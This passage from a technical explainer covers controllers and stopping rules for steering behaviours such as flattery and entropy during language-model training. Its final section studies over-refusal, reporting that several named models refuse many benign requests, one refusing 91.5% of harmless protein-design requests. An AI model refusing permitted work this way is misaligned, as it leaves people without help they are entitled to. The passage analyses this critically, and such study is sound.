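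In one task, the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained with both integral and proportional-integral control. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit during training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually toward the new limit and overshoot it less.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the multiplier has to be ten times as large to balance it, so the same gains have only a tenth of the effect. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning curves then looked nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. A similar correction could help in preference training, where a retrained reward model may spread its scores more widely than the old one.

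Later work with robots found PID control more sensitive to the choice of gains. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that gains that work well for one task rarely suit another. Their alternative estimates the disturbance acting on the cost and cancels it. It also starts the limit at the current cost and tightens it smoothly, which avoids a large initial error. They report up to 74% fewer violations than existing methods.

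Tuning is even harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tried PID multipliers on a task with multiple constraints and found fairly stable tracking only in a narrow range of gains, including K_I = 0.001. A developer who limits flattery, length and refusals in the same run may have the same problem, because each penalty changes the model that the other two controllers are measuring.

### Why momentum makes it worse

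Developers might hope that a better optimizer for the multiplier would solve the problem. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, proved that standard momentum is itself a form of proportional-integral control, with a smoothed proportional term. For a step size η and momentum μ, the equivalent gains are

$$K_I = \frac{\eta}{1-\mu}, \qquad K_P = -\frac{\eta\,\mu}{(1-\mu)^2}$$

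The proportional gain is negative whenever μ is positive. With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, the integral gain is 0.1 and the proportional gain is −0.9. A negative K_P reduces damping, so momentum strengthens the oscillation and the multiplier keeps rising quickly even after the violation has begun to shrink.

Sohrabi and colleagues also trained image classifiers in which at most 30% of each layer could remain active. The ordinary multiplier pushed layers 5.2 to 27.8 percentage points below this limit, which wasted capacity. With a momentum of 0.3, they were 2.3 to 26.3 points below. A proportional-integral controller kept every layer between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it. Test accuracy was 86.2% with the controller and 84.1% with the ordinary multiplier.

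Raising the proportional gain steadily reduced the overshoot in these tests, and at high values the model stopped short of the limit. If the same pattern holds for their task, a developer can search for a good value by repeatedly halving the range. The results also show that overshoot can mean enforcing a limit too strictly. For example, a run that limits flattery could end while the penalty is still too high, leaving the model colder than the developer wanted.

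### The last checkpoint in constrained preference training

Evidence from language models is thinner. One of the GPT-2 methods in the previous section had multipliers that swung widely. *RedRFT* (2025), which fine-tunes language models to write adversarial prompts while limiting gibberish, warns that a poor learning rate for the multiplier causes severe oscillation and unstable training.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies this oscillation in preference training. Many guarantees for multiplier methods cover only the average of all the models produced during a run. If flattery swings between 5% and 15%, the average may match a 10% target, but the developer normally releases the last model, which could be anywhere in that range.

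Their simplest example has no damping at all. If the model and the multiplier update at the same time, every step multiplies their distance from the solution by

$$\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}$$

where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the two affect each other. This number is always greater than 1, so the run spirals outward. With ασ = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The continuous equation with a = 0 predicts swings of constant size, so here the growth comes entirely from taking discrete steps.

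Li and colleagues propose a method that predicts the next step for both the model and the multiplier, then corrects the prediction. They prove that its last iterate converges to the best model that satisfies the limits, and that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof requires suitable step sizes, bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every response some minimum probability, and at least one model that satisfies every limit by some margin. For neural networks, under further assumptions, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

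Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that chooses between two responses. The reward favours the first, but a constraint limits it to 30% of choices. The KL coefficient is 0.05, and both step sizes are 0.6. The ordinary method fails to settle, while theirs converges. In a linear approximation near the solution, the ordinary method's error grows by about 2.3% per step if both updates happen at once. The example demonstrates instability well, but the approximation also suggests that the ordinary method would converge with a multiplier step below about 0.24, because the KL penalty would then supply enough damping.

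In their larger test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful within a safety limit, using about 27,000 prompts. They chose step sizes that would make the ordinary method unstable. Their method reached the limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary one ended with worse safety. Their method also did better on test prompts for both helpfulness and safety, as scored by the same models that guided the training. This is good evidence that the method tolerates aggressive step sizes, but it doesn't show how often ordinary preference training oscillates.

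In that test, they used standard PPO for the language model and changed the multiplier's step from the current violation g_t to

$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

The first part of the right-hand side is the integral term, and the second is a proportional term with the same gain. Sohrabi and colleagues had already noted that this kind of prediction is a special case of proportional-integral control. The method is therefore the same remedy that worked for the robots, under a different name and applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

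### Holding entropy at a target

Controllers can also hold quantities other than KL divergence near a target. The clearest example is entropy, which measures how random the model's choice of each token is. Entropy often collapses during reinforcement learning, and the model stops trying new approaches. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used proportional-integral control to keep entropy near a target while training models to solve mathematics problems.

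Their method relies on two opposing effects. Reinforcing successful responses tends to lower entropy, and discouraging unsuccessful ones tends to raise it. The controller multiplies the weight of successful responses by 1 + u and that of unsuccessful ones by 1 − u, where

$$u_k = K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k$$

Here e is entropy minus its target, and I is the sum of earlier values of e. If entropy is too high, u is positive and successful responses get more weight. Yang and colleagues adjust the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%, because these tokens affect entropy most.

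Near the target, their analysis gives a simple recurrence for the error:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - C\,(K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k) + D$$

C is how strongly entropy responds to the controller, and D is the drift that training would cause without the controller. With proportional control alone, the error stops changing when it equals D/(CK_P). If entropy drifts down by 0.002 per step, C is 0.1 and K_P is 1, the error settles at 0.02, so with a target of 0.10, entropy settles at 0.08. The proportional thermostat left the room at 62°F for the same reason, and an integral term removes the error in both cases.

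Yang and colleagues find such a drift in off-policy training, where a slightly outdated copy of the model writes the training responses. For on-policy training, where the current model writes them, they prove that proportional control is enough if the two opposing effects balance exactly at the target entropy. But entropy fell continually in their on-policy run without a controller, so the balance may be only approximate, and some integral control is probably worth having in on-policy training too.

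The recurrence also shows when this controller would oscillate. For small gains its damping ratio is approximately

$$\zeta \approx \frac{K_P}{2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{K_I}}$$

Yang and colleagues used K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. If the proportional term removes 1% of the error per step (C = 0.01), the damping ratio is 0.5, and it rises to 1 when C is about 0.04. The same gains can therefore give a smooth approach in one run and visible swings in another, depending on how quickly the model responds.

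In the experiments, entropy stayed near its target of 0.1 in both on-policy and off-policy training. Only the full controller kept it there in off-policy training, and proportional control alone did not. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | No controller | Proportional only | Proportional-integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 55.2% | – | 58.7% |
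| Off-policy | 49.3% | 52.2% | 54.7% |

These runs show that a language model can respond predictably enough for a simple controller. They don't show that the method improves preference training, because a program could check the answers in these runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the target by hand.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that makes entropy oscillate on purpose. It switches to raising entropy when entropy falls to 20% of its initial value, and back to lowering it when entropy reaches an upper threshold that declines during training. On one mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24.4% to 31.1%. A schedule that raised entropy once and then lowered it reached 33.1%, so the improvement probably came from preventing entropy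 collapse, not from the oscillation.

### Recognising and fixing it

A developer can check for oscillation by plotting the behaviour and its penalty weight against training steps. In an oscillating loop, the behaviour crosses its limit in both directions at fairly regular intervals, and the weight peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the behaviour does. Reward usually swings as well. Random noise also makes the behaviour cross its limit in both directions, but without the regular intervals or the lag.

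The sizes of successive peaks give an estimate of the damping ratio. If flattery rises 4 points above its limit, then 2, then 1, each peak is half the one before, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.11. Changing the multiplier's learning rate tests whether the feedback loop is causing the swings. In a lightly damped loop, quadrupling the rate should roughly halve the time between peaks. If the interval stays the same, something else is probably causing the swings, such as the order of the training data.

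If the penalty weight climbs steadily while the behaviour stays above its limit, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the penalty may still be too small to affect the model. Neither is an oscillation problem, so more damping won't help.

A proportional term is usually the best remedy to try first for a true oscillation, because it adds damping without making the controller slower to correct a lasting error. A quadratic penalty on the violation has a similar effect. The developer should also check that the multiplier's optimizer doesn't use positive momentum.

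Lowering the integral gain also raises the damping ratio, but it lets the behaviour go further past the limit at first. A lower gain is most useful when the penalty weight jumps between extremes or reacts much faster than the model can learn. Tightening the limit gradually can reduce the initial overshoot.

Proportional and derivative terms need smoothing when measurements are noisy. In a fairness experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues, an unsmoothed proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable, and heavy smoothing fixed this. But smoothing also adds delay. Stooke and colleagues used a moving average that keeps 95% of its previous value at each update, so its information is 19 updates old on average. In the flattery example with a damping ratio of 0.2, this delay is about a seventh of a cycle, enough to weaken the damping noticeably.

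A run that starts far above its limit is prone to windup, the accumulation of past error, which is also a risk for the KL controllers. The simplest protection is to cap the accumulated error or the penalty weight. *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for the constrained-training library OmniSafe, lists a maximum penalty among its settings, along with the three gains and separate smoothing for the proportional and derivative terms. The cap has to be higher than the penalty the run eventually needs, or the behaviour will settle above its limit.

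*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary PID control still oscillated on its robot tasks, and replaced the integral term's sum of past errors with a weighted average. The average can't exceed the largest error, but older errors gradually lose their weight in it. Once the run is steady, the average equals the current error, so the integral term acts as a second proportional term, and the penalty can stay above zero only if some violation remains. For example, if the run needs a penalty of 0.1 and the proportional and integral gains add up to 0.1, flattery settles one point above its limit.

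## Early stopping, checkpoint selection and interpolation

The controllers described so far adjust a penalty or a reward during training. A developer can instead train with an objective that has no target, and control the result by choosing which model to keep. Early stopping ends the run when a measurement crosses a threshold. Checkpoint selection picks one of the saved copies after the run. Interpolation makes a new model between two copies, such as the reference model and the final one.

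These methods suit a run that passes its target and never returns, since the model has about the right amount of the behaviour at some step. The behaviour stops changing when training ends, because the optimizer's momentum has no effect without further updates. The main risk in early stopping is measuring too late. If flattery rises by 0.1 percentage points per step and the developer measures it every 50 steps, the run can pass its limit by almost 5 points before anyone notices. A developer who has saved checkpoints can easily undo this by returning to an earlier one.

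### Signals for ending a run

The most direct sign that training has gone too far is the model's behaviour, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to measure (OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the flattery in its 2025 GPT-4o update). Researchers have therefore looked for more general signs. The proxy reward can't serve as one, because it usually keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked.

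Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, count unusual responses. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256. It learns to keep the information that predicts raters' choices and discard the rest. They then measure how far each new response lies from the responses of the model before reinforcement learning:

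$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here s is the compressed response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier model's compressed responses. D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in directions where responses normally vary little. If the earlier responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the software can calculate how improbable each new response is. It flags those with a probability below 1%. The signal is the share of responses it flags, which would be about 1% for a model that had not changed.

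In runs with an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged the stopped model's responses to be much better than those from the full run, and also better than those from a run with a KL penalty. They had chosen the penalty coefficient by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, so the comparison was not obviously unfair.

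However, the comparison covered only general instructions and helpfulness prompts, and the penalty performed poorly on the helpfulness prompts. A model trained with the paper's own reward model won 64.4% of helpfulness comparisons against the penalized model and 58.5% against the unpenalized one. On harmlessness prompts, where overoptimization was worse, the penalty reduced that win rate from 63.6% to 34.9%, so it would have been a much stronger baseline for early stopping.

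The detector may also miss a moderate excess of an ordinary behaviour such as flattery. If the original model already flatters in 10% of its responses, flattering responses are part of the normal range, and a rise to 30% might produce few outliers. Miao and colleagues checked the detector by having GPT-4 label responses as faulty if they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic, but they did not include flattery. The detector also requires their special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to bad responses.

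DPO and IPO have no separate reward model to monitor, so Shi and colleagues looked at the language model's token probabilities. Both methods tend to make the preferred responses in the training data less likely, as long as the rejected ones become even less likely. A small decrease helped, because it made the model's writing more varied, but a larger one hurt. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between this likelihood and the win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line.

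Their first warning sign is that the entropy of the ten most likely tokens starts to fall after rising. With only two possible tokens, for example, entropy is 0.72 bits when the preferred token has a probability of 80%, rises to 1 bit at 50%, and drops back to 0.72 bits at 20%. A fall in entropy after a rise therefore suggests that the preferred token has become less likely than the alternatives. For DPO and IPO, entropy and win probability often changed direction at about the same time.

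With a third loss function, entropy kept rising while the model got worse. The warning sign in that case was a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which means the model more often picks an unlikely token and may, for example, switch languages mid-sentence. A developer would therefore need to watch both quantities. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but their evidence is that the curves turn together, which is weaker than a test of models stopped by the rule. A turning point also becomes visible only after the run has passed it, so the rule works best with saved checkpoints.

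Other rules are meant to end hopeless runs early. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, search for good training settings by testing many on a small model. They abandon a trial if the KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step for five steps in a row, at least doubling. They also abandon it if the reward falls by more than 10% per step, or stays at zero, for five steps. They use the time saved to try more settings.

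With these rules, the search found settings that gave 88.17% accuracy on a test of school mathematics, compared with 86.35% without the rules. The test has about 1,320 problems, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which is only weak evidence that the rules help.

A rule like this catches sudden instability but would miss slow drift past a target. If KL divergence grows by 2% per step, it doubles every 35 steps without triggering the rule. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, it grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Such growth exceeds 15% per step only in about the first 14 steps, when the run may be healthy.

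### Choosing among saved copies

In checkpoint selection, the developer saves, say, 20 copies of the model during training, measures the behaviour in each and keeps the one closest to the target. The developer therefore does not have to recognise the right moment to stop while the run is under way.

Checkpoints should be closest together where the model changes fastest. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two models through 960 steps of reinforcement learning and found that most of the change in their weights came in the first 200 to 400 steps. In one model, 80% of the total change in the attention layers had happened by step 400. Only four of ten evenly spaced checkpoints from that run would cover this 80%. However, a behaviour can keep changing after the weights have nearly settled, so it would be safer to space checkpoints by a quick measurement of the behaviour.

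The harder problem is noise. If a model flatters in a fraction p of its responses, the standard error of a rate measured on n prompts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true rate of 10% measured on 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so measurements between 6% and 14% are unremarkable. This noise is a bigger problem when choosing among many checkpoints. Suppose the target is 10% and all 20 checkpoints have a true flattery rate of 12%. If the measurement errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one checkpoint scores between 9.5% and 10.5%. The developer would probably think the search had succeeded, even though every checkpoint was 2 percentage points above the target.

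Real checkpoints differ in their true rates, which makes the measurements more informative but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the true rates average 14%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A checkpoint that scores 10% on 200 prompts then has an expected true rate of about 11.6%, calculated with the same ratio of signal to total variance as for the noisy proxy score earlier. On average, 40% of the measured distance from the mean is sampling noise. If the checkpoint scored 10% on 2,000 prompts, its expected true rate would be 10.3%.

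The bias is larger when a developer picks the checkpoint with the most extreme score instead of the one closest to a target. The lowest of 20 independent measurements lies about 1.9 standard errors below the average. If all 20 checkpoints flatter 10% of the time, the one with the lowest measured rate will score about 6%.

One remedy is to use 200 prompts to narrow the field to three checkpoints, then test each of those on 2,000 new prompts, which reduces the standard error to 0.7 points. Because behaviour usually changes gradually during a run, the developer can also fit a smooth curve to all the measurements and choose the step where it crosses the target. If the change is roughly linear, a line fitted to 20 independent measurements has a standard error of about 0.5 points in the middle of the run and 0.9 at the ends.

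Measuring every checkpoint on the same prompts makes the checkpoints easier to compare. But if those prompts tend to elicit flattery, all the scores will be too high, and fitting a curve won't correct that.

### Why the final score needs a separate test

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, report mathematical reasoning runs in which the training reward kept rising while accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked and then fell. KL penalties with coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 stopped the model from improving. Their method goes back to the best checkpoint and continues training from there, adding a correct answer from that checkpoint to each group of new responses.

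The paper selects all its reported checkpoints by AIME24 score and also reports AIME24 as a result. The table shows the method's accuracy gains, in percentage points, on AIME24 and on two competition sets not used for selection. DAPO and QAE are the training algorithms the method starts from.

| Model and algorithm | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | +5.9 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
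| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | +1.8 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | +11.2 | +6.4 | +8.6 |

The AIME24 gain exceeds the AIME25 gain in all three rows, as one would expect if luck had inflated it. But the AMC gain exceeds the AIME24 gain in two of the rows, so the table doesn't show how much of the AIME24 gain was luck.

Random variation could account for a few points. Huang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem, or 960 in total, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points for a fixed set of problems. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would therefore score up to 3 points too high. They chose the baseline checkpoints in the same way, so some of this inflation cancels out, though a longer run usually offers more checkpoints to choose from. Random variation could explain the gain of 1.8 points, with almost no gain on AIME25, but the gain of 11.2 points is too large.

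The AIME25 and AMC results are the better evidence that the method works, because nobody used them to choose the checkpoints. Similarly, a developer who uses one set of prompts to find a checkpoint with a 10% flattery rate should report the rate measured on a different set.

Huang and colleagues also tested further training from a checkpoint past its peak. Training from step 140, the peak, reached a clearly higher final accuracy than training from step 200, after the decline, although both runs improved on their starting points. In preference training, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* likewise found that overoptimized models are hard to recover. When more training will follow, stopping a little early is probably safer than stopping a little late.

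### One stopping time and several behaviours

A stopping time is a single number, so it can generally put only one behaviour on target. Suppose a chatbot's warmth score starts at 2 out of 10 and approaches 8, closing half the remaining gap every 139 steps. Its flattery rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The developer wants a warmth of 5 and at most 10% flattery. Flattery reaches 10% at step 50, when warmth is only 3.3. By the time warmth reaches 5, at step 139, flattery is at 19%. No checkpoint from this run meets both targets, so saving more checkpoints or measuring them more accurately would not help.

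Experiments show the same kind of conflict. Shi and colleagues found that models that kept the preferred responses more likely did better on two tests of factual recall, but win probability on open-ended prompts was highest at an intermediate likelihood. The best checkpoint for open-ended writing may therefore not be the best one for factual recall. With Miao and colleagues' reward model, quality declined late in training on harmlessness prompts but not on helpfulness prompts.

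A developer can compromise, for example by accepting a warmth of 4 and 13% flattery. To do better, they have to change the path that training follows, perhaps by penalizing flattery, and then choose a stopping point on the new path.

### Changing β after training

A developer can also adjust a model after training without returning to an earlier checkpoint. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* how to approximate the result of training with a different KL coefficient β while the model generates its response.

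The method follows from the formula for the optimal model, in which each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by e raised to r/β. Dividing the trained model's probability by the reference model's recovers this factor, apart from a constant. Raising it to a power λ gives e raised to λr/β, which is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

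Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Setting λ = 0.5 doubles the effective β, and λ = 2 halves it.

The earlier example, in which training with β = 0.5 raised flattery from 10% to 45%, shows how a developer might use this. The log-odds of flattery change in proportion to λ, which gives these rates:

| λ | Effective β | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change from reference | 10% |
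| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 0.675 | 0.74 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 86% |

A developer who wanted 30% can set λ to 0.675 instead of training again with β = 0.74. Finding that value is much easier than controlling a training run, because a change in λ takes full effect at once and the only delay is the time needed to test the model. Two measurements, at λ = 0 and λ = 1, are enough for a first estimate, and a third can check it. As with checkpoints, the final rate should be measured on new prompts.

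In practice the software can't use the exact formula, because it would have to add up the probabilities of all possible responses. Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time. If h stands for the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, the next token comes from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_{\mathrm{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

This is only an approximation, because it ignores how the rest of the response could turn out. Suppose a response can begin in two ways, and both models choose each opening half the time. The first opening can lead to either a very high-scoring or a low-scoring response, while the second always leads to the same medium-scoring one. At λ = 2 the exact formula makes the first opening more likely, because its best continuation gains the most. If the high-scoring continuation is reweighted 7.4 times as strongly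 as the low-scoring one, the first opening should appear 61% of the time, but the token-by-token version leaves it at 50%.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that adjusted models behaved very much like models retrained with the corresponding β. Their example is a request for help making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model gave instructions. At 1/6 it produced a disclaimer about not condoning crime, followed by a general overview. At 1 the response advised against the idea, and at 10 it still objected, but its words had begun to run together. Lee and colleagues use the same mixture of logits for the estimates in their DPO method.

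The method runs two models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising β and then retraining once with that value. Their interpretation of λ assumes that training came close to the optimal model for its β. If the developer stopped the run early, λ still moves the model between its starting and final behaviour, but β/λ no longer predicts how a retrained model would behave.

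### How behaviour changes along the path

Changing λ amounts to changing the strength of optimization, so the earlier covariance formula also applies here. In theory, the average of any behaviour changes smoothly with λ, though the change can slow down or reverse.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, measured how several abilities change with the mixing coefficient λ. They added one layer at the bottom of a model and trained only it with DPO. During generation, they run the model both with and without the trained layer and mix the two sets of logits using λ, as above. The table shows some of their results at five settings of λ. Arena-Hard scores are win rates on difficult open-ended prompts, and GSM8K scores are percentages of school mathematics problems solved. The second-turn score is out of 10 and measures how well the model handles a follow-up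 question.

| Model and test | λ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second turn | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 82.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 57.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 54.7 |

The scores change fairly gradually between settings but peak at different values of λ. For the Qwen model, the best of the five settings is 1.5 for open-ended prompts, 0.5 for follow-up questions and 0 for mathematics. Increasing λ from 0 to 1.5 raises the Arena-Hard score by 42 points and lowers the GSM8K score by 13. Like a stopping time, λ is a single number, so it cannot be set to the best value for all three tasks at once.

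The curves also depend on the model. Across the same range of λ, the Qwen model's mathematics score fell steadily, while the Llama model's rose and then fell, so a setting found on one model may not suit another. Zhu and colleagues tested only five settings and could have missed a narrow peak. The results make it plausible that flattery would change gradually with λ, but none of these tests measures warmth or flattery, so a developer would have to measure it.

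### Interpolating the weights

Mixing the weights of two models avoids the cost of running both. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of two copies, the new model has weights

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

and runs at the normal speed. A network's logits are not a linear function of its weights, however, so this doesn't give the same model as mixing the logits. If the two copies are close together, the difference in a logit is approximately

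$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference between the two sets of weights and H is the curvature of the logit. The discrepancy is largest halfway between the copies, and it quadruples if they are twice as far apart. Interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints should therefore be more predictable than interpolating between the reference model and the end of a long run. Liu and colleagues found that mixing weights was feasible but worked less well than mixing logits.

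The two copies also need a common origin. *Rewarded soups* (2023) mixed models that started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on different rewards. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, which means roughly that quality doesn't collapse on the straight line between two sets of weights. *Rewarded soups* treats this as a working hypothesis that depends on a good pretrained starting point. Checkpoints from one run share an origin, so they are good candidates for interpolation, but the developer should still test the interpolated model for general quality and the target behaviour.

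Suppose one checkpoint produces flattery 8% of the time and the next 14%, and the target is 10%. If the rate changes linearly with λ, the interpolation weight on the second checkpoint, the right λ is 0.33. If the log-odds change linearly instead, it is 0.39. The difference between these two values of λ changes the flattery rate by about 0.3 points, which is too little to detect with 200 prompts. The developer would gain more from measuring the two checkpoints accurately than from choosing λ more precisely.

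Interpolation toward the starting point can also serve as a partial reset between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared this with starting each round from the original supervised model. Starting over was the most reliable, and no other method achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The interpolated models began each round further from the original, so they carried over some of the earlier drift. They did considerably better with a larger reward model, probably because it led to less overoptimization.

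With more than two models, interpolation can adjust more than one behaviour. A developer could train one copy for warmth and another for correcting users' mistakes, then add part of each change to the reference model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda_1\,(\theta_{\mathrm{warm}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda_2\,(\theta_{\mathrm{correct}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This gives the developer a separate coefficient for each target, which a stopping time cannot provide. The coefficients won't act independently if training for warmth has also made the first copy more reluctant to correct people, so the developer has to measure both behaviours at every setting they try.

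## Measuring a behaviour and stating its target

Response length is easy to measure and set a target for, but caution is harder. A chatbot may refuse too many harmless requests because its safety training went too far, or because it can't tell those requests from harmful ones. In the second case, turning down safety training would make it answer more harmful requests as well.

### Refusal as a threshold

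Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. For refusal, the evidence is a score for how harmful a request looks, and the model refuses any request that scores above a threshold t. Suppose that the scores of benign requests are normally distributed around 0 and those of harmful requests around d, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

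$$P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmful}) = \Phi(d - t), \qquad P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{benign}) = \Phi(-t)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table shows what a model with a separation of d = 2 can do.

| Threshold t | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 64% | 5% |

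A developer cannot refuse 98% of harmful requests and only 5% of benign ones with any threshold. The threshold would have to be 1.64 standard deviations above the benign average and 2.05 below the harmful one, so the two averages would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations apart.

Changing a penalty weight or a KL coefficient can move the refusal threshold, but it doesn't improve a model's ability to recognise harm. The separation between harmful and harmless requests may change during a run, but choosing when to stop can only select the checkpoint that separates them best. The Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process may have separated them poorly. If the word "kill" makes a model score an innocent question the same as a violent one, no threshold can allow the first and refuse the second.

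Researchers can estimate both quantities from refusal rates. If H is the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of benign ones, and z the inverse of Φ, then

$$d = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here c is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a lower c means a model that refuses more.

### Which of the two is wrong?

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, fitted this model to 13 language models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and c moved in the same direction in all 13 models. The separation hardly changed by comparison.

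More detailed instructions had a similar effect. As the prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36 while the separation stayed near 2.4. For a model with those values, refusals of harmful requests would rise from 76% to 80%, and refusals of benign ones from 4.4% to 5.9%. A more detailed safety prompt therefore mostly increases refusals of both kinds.

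Among models tested on all 850 requests, the separation ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. At a false refusal rate of 5%, the model with the lowest separation would refuse about 25% of harmful requests and the one with the highest about 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.08, the only figure above 3.7, but it and the other two proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The subset shared by all 13 models had eight harmful requests, so changing one verdict would move a model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 12.5 percentage points.

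These results come from system prompts rather than training, so they don't rule out training that improves separation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FalseReject benchmark team reduced over-refusal by fine-tuning models on structured reasoning about borderline requests, and that this didn't make the models less safe. Lowering the pressure to refuse would not have reduced over-refusal while keeping the models as safe.

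*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how refusing a lot differs from refusing well. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task but have different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a "dual-use" protein such as a toxin. The researchers tested 19 models in May 2026. The last column of this table applies the formula above to the refusal rates of four of those models.

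| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2.8 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model and barely distinguished benign requests from dual-use ones. If its threshold were set so that it refused 5% of benign requests, it would refuse only about 9% of dual-use ones.

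Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign requests, up from 33% for its predecessor, while both models refused every dual-use request. Weidener and colleagues call this a loss of calibration because the gap between the refusal rates for dual-use and benign requests shrank from 67 to 23 points. However, that gap also depends on the threshold. In the first table, it is 68 points at a threshold of 1 and 48 points at a threshold of 0, although the separation is 2 in both rows. Opus 4.7 may therefore distinguish benign from dual-use requests as well as its predecessor but have a lower threshold, which a developer could raise.

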